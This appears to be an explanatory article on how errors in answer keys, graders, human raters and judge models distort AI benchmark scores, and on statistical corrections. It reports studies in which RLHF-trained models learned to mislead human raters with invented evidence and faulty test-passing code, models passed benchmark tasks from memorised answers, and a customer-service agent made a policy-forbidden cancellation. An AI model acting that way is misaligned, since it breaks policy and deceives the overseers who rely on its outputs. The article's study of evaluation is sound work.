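| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
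| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Many of the grader errors are easy to recognise. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight *P* resting on top. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6*P*/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grading program compares how formulas are written and gave the answer zero. PRISM-Physics also marks by fixed rules. UGPhysics adds a judge model that can recognise equivalent answers, and its auditors found only three grader errors.

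The program that extracts an answer from a response can fail before the answer is compared with the key. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, report that their own program extracted an answer from only 44% of one model's responses to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It counted the other 56% as wrong, so even a perfect model writing in that style could not have scored above 44%. While fixing another fault, they introduced a new one that made some of their measurements exactly zero, and they noticed it only because they inspected the raw probabilities.

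Benchmark errors take more expertise to find. The answer to one HLE-Physics question is a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the key gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question about how long an electron takes to reach a detector gives no distance or speed. The key listed 33 nanoseconds, and the model replied that the question didn't include enough information to answer. A CritPt question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

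Removing these problems makes the model's real mistakes easier to study. In all four attempts at one HLE-Physics question, the model found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

### Checking only what the model got wrong

The before and after scores in the table are more comparable on some benchmarks than on others. For the first four, Ansari and colleagues sent auditors only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run, and dropped the ones with benchmark errors. Nobody checked the questions where the model's answer had originally been marked correct.

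The second model in the earlier example is right on 970 of 1,000 questions and matches the faulty key on 950. An audit of only its 50 apparent errors would find that 35 were right and raise its score from 950 to 985. That is 15 above its true score, because the audit would not check the 15 wrong answers that match the key.

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the 202 questions in the audit run and had at least one answer accepted on each of the other 104. The auditors found 86 of the failed questions defective. Without those, the corrected test consists of the 104 questions that the model had already passed at least once and 12 that it had failed, so a high score for the model on this test would be partly due to how the questions were selected.

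The published percentages support this. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions means an average of about 96 accepted answers, and 78.7% on 116 questions means about 91. So the model's score on HLE-Physics rose because the number of questions fell, with no gain in accepted answers. If 20 of the 104 unchecked questions were also defective, and the model had passed them every time, removing them would lower the score to about 74%.

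The selection may also favour the model that produced it. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics before the audit and 78.7% after it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 47.0% to 75.7%. The resulting three-point gap is small and could have other causes, but a test built around one model's failures is a poor way to compare that model with another.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the question sets differ. They reply that the model often answered correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so the excluded questions aren't simply ones it couldn't do. This is a fair reason to exclude each of those questions, but it doesn't show how many of the unchecked questions are defective.

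CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, gives much cleaner evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had done on them. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after these changes. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and here the rise does mean that more answers were accepted, about 43 instead of 30.

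CritPt is harder to interpret because its official reference answers are secret. The auditors covered 56 of its 70 challenges and worked out the answers themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before they repaired any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the original 32.3%. Most of the difference therefore comes from the marking or the official answers, and outsiders can't tell which. The auditors had to verify their results independently, but they were allowed to use AI tools, so their answers may also share some of the model's mistakes.

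The auditors' verdicts are not fully reliable either. On the four benchmarks where they reviewed only failures, the auditors were doctoral students who saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review alongside each question, either of which could have swayed them. Two auditors reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on the cause in 71% of cases, and a third person settled the rest. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In 22 cases (11%), the two auditors disagreed about whether the model itself was at fault.

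### Tests built from questions that models fail

Some benchmarks are built using the same selection. When models do well on a test, a common way to make a harder one is to keep only the questions they still get wrong. But a correct answer is also marked wrong when the answer key has an error, so this filter keeps questions with faulty keys along with hard ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with a recent relabelling of the whole set. Taking the new labels as the truth, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. Guo's figures imply that about 21% of the mislabelled photographs fall into this group, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group are the kind of photograph that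 the creator of a hard test wants, with one labelled object, a correct label and no classifier that recognised it.

Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs that passed, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Better models make stricter filters, so the problem should grow as models improve.

Careful human selection can prevent many errors in an answer key. For ImageNet-A, a test made from photographs that one network misclassified, people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo found that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the photographs that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet rescoring those photographs with new labels changed the best model's accuracy on them by only one percentage point, so a high rate of key errors doesn't always mean a large error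 in the score.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam tried their questions on several leading models and could submit only those that the models failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert review. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models always failed those, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have wrong answers. The 5% is only an assumption, but it shows how the filter could concentrate errors that reviewers would then have to catch. Reviewers weren't required to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

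The number of remaining wrong answers is in dispute. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is probably a solid.

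The benchmark's developers then ran their own review of a subset that also included health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question with at least one dissenting expert. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may therefore come from the rule for counting an error, and the rest from the choice of questions. The 86 defective physics questions, at least 43% of the 202, were counted under another definition, which includes questions that are missing information.

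Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, whether or not models had failed them. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so 1,143 is not a count of errors in the answer key. The uncertain questions include some that experts couldn't agree on and some that depend on unstated assumptions, so a good part of the exam may have no definite answer.

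The revision raised most models' accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. It also made the models look much better calibrated. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale where 0 is perfect. As with the 98% model, right answers that the key rejected had looked like overconfident mistakes. Phan and colleagues had reported calibration errors above 70 for most models and concluded that the models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Errors in the key appear to have caused part of that miscalibration, though GPT-5.2 still had an error of 36 on the full revised set.

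Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, and one of the models they tested was Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It gained 8.2 points, about as much as the others, so there is no obvious sign that the revisions favoured it. A subtler risk comes from using several AI models to help check the answers and propose repairs. People made the final decisions, but if many models make the same mistake, a reviewer may take their agreement as evidence that the key is wrong.

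### Software tests

For programming tasks, the usual answer key is a set of automatic tests that run the code. Good tests accept any correct solution, which avoids the problem of equivalent answers. But tests can be incomplete and reject code that works, or unsound and pass code that doesn't.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source Python projects. The model receives the original bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks.

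In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three faults.

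This audit also covered only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models did pass flawed tasks, apparently by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original repairs from memory. A model that has seen the answers can pass even an unreasonable test, just as a model that repeats an answer key's errors gets credit for them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified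 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI retracts that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated those under human supervision and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

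The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original repair. In other cases the tests were too lenient and accepted an incomplete repair.

Lenient tests are harder to notice because the wrong answers they accept look like successes, so an audit that starts from a model's failures will usually miss them. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, compared with the 4.1% that the AI agents found.

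Wrong rejections and wrong passes can cancel out in an average. Suppose a system writes working code for 70 of 100 tasks. The tests reject 9 of the working programs and pass 9 of the 30 faulty ones. The measured score is still the correct 70%, but 18 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. To learn whether the system's confidence can guide a user, an evaluator has to estimate both error rates by auditing a sample that includes passes as well as failures.

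As systems improve, wrongly accepted programs distort the score less and wrongly rejected ones distort it more. Suppose the tests reject 5% of working programs and pass 10% of faulty ones. A system that is right 20% of the time then gains 8 percentage points from faulty programs that pass and loses 1 from working programs that are rejected. A system that is right 95% of the time gains half a point and loses almost 5. The 10% can also rise, because developers often train models on tests of this kind, and training can teach a model to write faulty programs that pass.

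In 2025, researchers found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successful.

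## Human raters and judge models in the oracle's place

Almost anyone who saw an empty response would mark it as a failure. People can also judge medical advice, essays and long conversations, for which nobody can write a reliable automatic test. But a rater, meaning a person who does this marking, can differ from the oracle in four ways:

- random error, such as misreading an answer, which the same rater might avoid on another day
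- systematic bias, such as a liking for long answers, which pushes many raters towards the same verdict
- lack of expertise, which leaves the rater to guess or go by appearances
- dependence on the system being judged, when its output shapes what the rater believes is correct

A majority vote reduces random error. Suppose each rater judges an ordinary answer correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that one answer in ten is wrong but so persuasive that each rater has an 80% chance of accepting it. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

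| Raters voting | Ordinary answers | Persuasive wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 85.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 88.4% |

Adding raters nearly eliminates mistakes on ordinary answers but makes verdicts on persuasive answers less accurate. Overall accuracy can't rise above 90%, no matter how many people vote.

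Voting doesn't supply expertise either. Raters who guess between "right" and "wrong" are correct half the time, and so is the majority of any odd number of them. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that crowds can label simple images but can't tell whether health advice is sound. A novice may judge the advice by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an emergency. Goldfarb and colleagues work mainly at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They acknowledge that experts' intuitions are reliable in fields with stable patterns and regular feedback but tend to fail in others, such as long-range political prediction.

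Dependence is easiest to prevent when a person can work out the answer alone. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise that people who check a judge model's verdicts shouldn't see those verdicts or know what result the researcher expects. But anyone marking an explanation has to read it, so some dependence usually remains.

### Agreement is not accuracy

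Evaluators who have no oracle to check their raters against often check them against each other. The plain rate of agreement can be misleading. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agreed on 91% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

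Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. With three raters, a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all ratings. If a panel is unanimous on half the items and split on the rest, and its ratings divide evenly between yes and no, observed agreement is 0.67, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.33.

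Two raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 are wrong but persuasive, and 20 are obviously wrong. If both raters reject only the obviously wrong ones, their kappa is 1, but 20% of their verdicts are wrong.

Good raters can also have a low kappa. If two raters are each right 95% of the time, make mistakes independently, and mark a set of answers of which half are correct, their kappa is 0.81. If 98% of the answers are correct, it falls to 0.25, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. A low kappa on the output of a very accurate system may therefore be a poor measure of the raters' accuracy.

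*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a similar effect. Im and a colleague judged whether a customer-service AI agent had complied with company policy in each of 120 conversations, and they agreed on 65.0%. After meeting to settle the criteria, they judged the conversations again and agreed on 74.2%. Kappa stayed at 0.306 because both had become more likely to answer "compliant", which raised chance agreement to about 63%.

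### Fifty knees and two reference standards

Studies of how well people work with AI also need someone to decide which answers are right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much their conclusions depended on that choice. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI classifier, at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis before they saw the classifier's answer, its confidence and a heatmap, and could then change their diagnosis.

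Radiologists grade these X-rays from 0 to 4. Grade 0 means no osteoarthritis, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 mean osteoarthritis. The X-rays came from a public repository, which labeled 25 of the knees grade 0 and 25 grade 2 or above. The researchers had trained the classifier on other labels from the same repository, and chose the images so that it would be right on exactly 35 of the 50.

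AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository labels. The researchers then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing the labels, the classifier's answers or the students' answers. After discussing their disagreements, this panel gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, which makes them indeterminate for a yes-or-no test. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

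The researchers scored the same decisions in several other ways. An odds ratio above 1 means that students did better with help:

| Correct answers taken from | Images | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | all 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | the 23 indeterminate ones | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Repository | the other 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | the same 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, counting grade 1 as healthy | all 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
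| Panel, counting grade 1 as osteoarthritis | all 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the two sets of labels give almost the same odds ratio. On the 23 X-rays where the panel saw no definite answer, students who saw the classifier's answer changed 116 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 26 right ones to wrong, by the repository's labels. On the 27 clear ones, the counts were 68 and 33. So 72% of the apparent net gain came from the unclear X-rays, where the classifier had moved students towards the repository's way of labelling.

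These results don't rule out a benefit from the classifier. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's odds ratio on the 27 images runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original 1.23. Two secondary tests on those images found a small benefit (*p* = 0.037 and 0.046). The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the panel found osteoarthritis in 21 of the 27 knees, so a student who diagnosed it every time would have scored 77.8%.

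The panel wasn't an oracle either. Before their discussion, its three members had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.381 on the yes-or-no question and only 0.181 on the five grades. They sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same three individual grades. Their average grade was also higher than the repository's (1.43 against 1.22), perhaps because they used a different threshold. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the results were unstable across two expert standards, and don't claim that the panel corrected the repository.

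The change of standard also changed which students seemed to trust the classifier too much. The panel found osteoarthritis in five knees that the repository called healthy. The classifier had called two of them healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from well-placed reliance to over-reliance. It had found osteoarthritis in the other three, so 101 decisions changed from over-reliance to well-placed reliance. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the repository's labels but slightly, though not significantly, more accurate by the panel's.

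### Answers that sound right

The students' classifier gave only a diagnosis, a number and a heatmap. Chatbots give reasons, and can state them boldly or at length.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Paid raters looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The raters missed more factual errors in assertive text. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

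Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But another test in the study suggests that general impressions affect judgements of fact. When raters saw a response next to a request it wasn't written for, they reported more factual errors in it, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

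Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, people gave the right answer the higher probability in about 59–60% of right-wrong pairs, where chance would give 50%. Confidence scores calculated from the models' internal probabilities did so in 75–78% of pairs.

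People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people's judgements became better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But an evaluator can't rely on such wording if developers have trained the system to win approval.

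Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied that kind of training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for output that people approve of, usually by means of an automatic imitation of their approval. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The models became hardly any more accurate, but raters accepted far more of their mistakes:

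| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Imitated human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Imitated chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass the few simple tests that raters wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not taking less care.

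Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their output was correct. Accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model had learned to choose better answers without learning to argue for them, and its weak explanations left raters unsure. Raters can therefore undervalue a correct answer as well as accept a wrong one.

These experiments used models now well out of date and set strict time limits, so their figures may not apply to current systems or to raters with more time. The raters' stated confidence also needs caution, because in the programming task they earned $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty, so these payments have the same fault as question-answer trust.

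Persuasion of this kind would raise a trust score. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.9. An oracle would give it a NetTrustScore of 0.66. Raters who accept every right answer and 41.0% of the wrong ones would put its accuracy at 82.3% and its trust score at 0.76. If training the system leads raters to accept 65.1% of its wrong answers, its measured accuracy rises to 89.5% and its trust score to 0.82, though it is still right only 70% of the time.

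The system now also looks almost perfectly calibrated, because raters accept 89.5% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9. Persuaded raters can make an overconfident system look well calibrated, whereas errors in an answer key can make an accurate system look overconfident. Switching to a proper scoring rule wouldn't solve either problem.

### Judge models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a judge model, which is an AI model that judges the output. Its verdicts can be very repeatable. Im had GPT-4.1-mini judge 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent serves airline or retail customers. The model judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of them.

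The judge model agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of conversations. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with a reference answer, which the judge didn't see. The agents succeeded in 53% of conversations by the benchmark's scoring and 96% by the judge's. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow anyone to cancel, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it.

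Im and the colleague had labelled whether the agent handled the task correctly in each of their 120 conversations, without seeing the benchmark's or the judge's verdict. The benchmark's scoring matched their labels in an estimated 82% of conversations, and the judge matched them in 58%. Passing every conversation would have matched them in 57%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were passes for tasks the agent had handled incorrectly.

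The human labels included 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden database change and 55 in which it did everything right. Im also gave these conversations to stronger judges, with and without the policy document. The table also includes a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
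|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document had little effect on the weaker judges but made the strongest one so strict that it rejected most of the good work. A judge's bias can therefore change direction when someone edits its instructions or replaces the model, and a statistical correction for one version may be wrong for the next.

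The simple rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the answer key to determine whether a change was due. It also can't check whether the agent made the right change, and it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the humans found fault with the agent's decision to change the database or leave it alone. The human labels have weaknesses too, since they came from the study's author and a colleague at the same company. The results expose a serious blind spot, but eleven forbidden changes are too few to measure it precisely.

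Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes similar leniency in a judge that scored software from 1 to 5. The judge gave one service a 4 for robustness, with praise for its conventional style, although the service would run out of memory under steady use. A human expert gave it a 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and described this error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged its value, so telling it to look more carefully might not have helped.

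Wahi tried six versions of the judge's instructions. Exact agreement with the reference scores ranged from 42.6% to 51.9%. Detailed new scoring rules brought no improvement, and the best result came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.

Senior engineers produced those reference scores for only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Wahi admits that this puts a model in the position the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. It also makes the results hard to interpret. The best judge matched 80% of the engineers' scores but 51.9% of the whole set, which implies that it matched only about 41% of the model's scores. Wahi attributes the gap to the judge's instructions being fitted too closely to the 15 human examples, but errors in the model's scores could also produce it.

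Dubois and colleagues warn that judge models can prefer long answers and sometimes prefer answers from themselves or from similar models. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 30% of the wrong answers from its own model family and 10% of the wrong answers from a rival. A system from its family that is right 78% of the time would score 84.6%, while a rival that is right 80% of the time would score 82%.

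A judge model that gives higher marks to answers from its own model family isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. To find out, an evaluator needs independent verdicts on the same answers. Dubois and colleagues say such preferences vary between datasets and recommend measuring them in the data at hand. They also suggest using several judge models and reviewing the cases on which they disagree. This can reveal one model's peculiarities, but it will miss mistakes that all the judges share.

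### When human judgement is the standard

Human raters can best replace the oracle on questions about people's own reactions, such as whether patients find a chatbot's tone kind. If the evaluator has asked enough careful people from the right population, their opinions determine the correct answer, and a judge model that disagrees with them is wrong.

Dubois and colleagues distinguish matters of judgement from matters of fact. One careful person may be enough to establish an objective fact, such as whether a software command succeeded, but judging harmfulness, quality or tone takes several raters because they will often disagree. Many evaluations mix the two. Someone who rates a medical answer for "quality" may mean that it was pleasant to read, which the rater knows best, or that its advice was sound, which the rater may not know. Asking separately about tone and accuracy helps, although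 Hosking and colleagues' raters had trouble separating such judgements.

Experts can judge a subtler quality fairly consistently. When Goldfarb and colleagues asked experts whether AI answers about the news were neutral, the experts' Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.72. The researchers attributed some of the remaining disagreements to "reasonable pluralism", meaning that informed people can differ in good faith. They refer these to a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. This gives the judge model a label to learn from, but the vote doesn't show that the minority was mistaken.

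Even on matters of fact, the best available check on human raters is often other people with more time. The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes per question. The reference answers used to identify their mistakes came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

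## Estimating reliability without an oracle

Nobody checked those groups against a better-informed one, so the number of mistakes in their reference answers is unknown. An evaluator can still estimate a system's reliability, but only by replacing the oracle with an assumption. The methods for doing this make different assumptions, so they fail in different ways.

### Questions with known answers

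An evaluator who makes up a question sometimes knows the answer in advance, as an oracle would. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but someone who produced the number by multiplying two primes already knows them.

Estimating reliability from constructed questions assumes that performance on them carries over to real ones. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 bugs in a large program, and a reviewer finds 80 of them and 40 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, those 40 are 80% of the real bugs, so the program had about 50 and 10 remain. If real bugs are subtler and the reviewer finds only 40% of them, the same results would mean that the program had 100 and 60 remain.

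Construction can also produce a wrong answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including several that test judge models. In one of these, RM-Bench, the judge chooses between two responses, and the one without a planted error counts as better. But some of its questions pair a very short correct response with a detailed flawed one. The missing detail can be a worse fault than the planted error, so the key can be wrong even though the evaluator knows for certain which response contains the error.

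### Correcting a judge with an audited sample

More often the questions are real, and the evaluator has thousands of verdicts from a cheap judge, such as a judge model, but can get careful verdicts on only a few hundred answers. Those answers form the audited sample, which the evaluator uses to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

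If a system's true accuracy is θ, the judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 69% of a system's answers, about 70% of all the answers are right, because (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.

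The raw pass rate is nearly correct here only because wrong passes and wrong rejections almost cancel out, as they can in software tests. This judge makes the gap between two systems' scores 30% smaller than the gap between their true accuracies. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations that use judge models still treat the verdicts as ground truth or adjust them only by rules of thumb.

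*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the audited sample more directly. It compares the judge's pass rate on the audited answers with the share that is actually right, and applies the difference to the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers. Suppose 140 of 200 audited answers are right and the judge passed 138 of the 200. The judge's pass rate is one percentage point too low, so the evaluator raises its pass rate on the remaining answers from 69% to 70%. This method needs no assumption about how the judge works, but the audited answers must be a random sample of the same population as the rest, and the auditors must be right.

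If the judge is poor, this correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. *PPI++* (2023) fixes that by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The next table compares the methods for the judge above, with 200 audited answers and an unlimited number of other verdicts from the judge:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
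|---|---|---|
| Audited answers alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ±6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.6 |

Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than an estimate from the audit alone, because it uses the audit only to learn the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 140 of the 200 answers were right.

Ignoring that evidence is an advantage when the audited answers came from a different system. Suppose an evaluator reuses the audit for a new system that is right 40% of the time, and the judge passes 48% of its answers. Prediction-powered inference adds the old one-point correction and gives 49%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 40%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends Rogan–Gladen for this reason, with a confidence interval that allows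 for chance in both the test and the audit. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals from raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when their correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be more than about 85% accurate. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time helps only if the system's own accuracy is between about 6% and 94%, which excludes many current systems on many tests. The researchers tried seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

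### When the judge's error rates change

Rogan–Gladen gave the right answer for the new system because the judge's error rates stayed the same, but those rates may differ for other systems. Suppose another system is right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are so persuasive that the judge rejects only half of them. The judge passes 74% of its answers, and a correction based on the old error rates raises that to 77%. This system then appears seven points better than the one that is right 70% of the time. The raw verdicts had wrongly put it five points ahead, so the correction increased its false lead.

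Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. He had judge models mark the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions whose correct answers he knew. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
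|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

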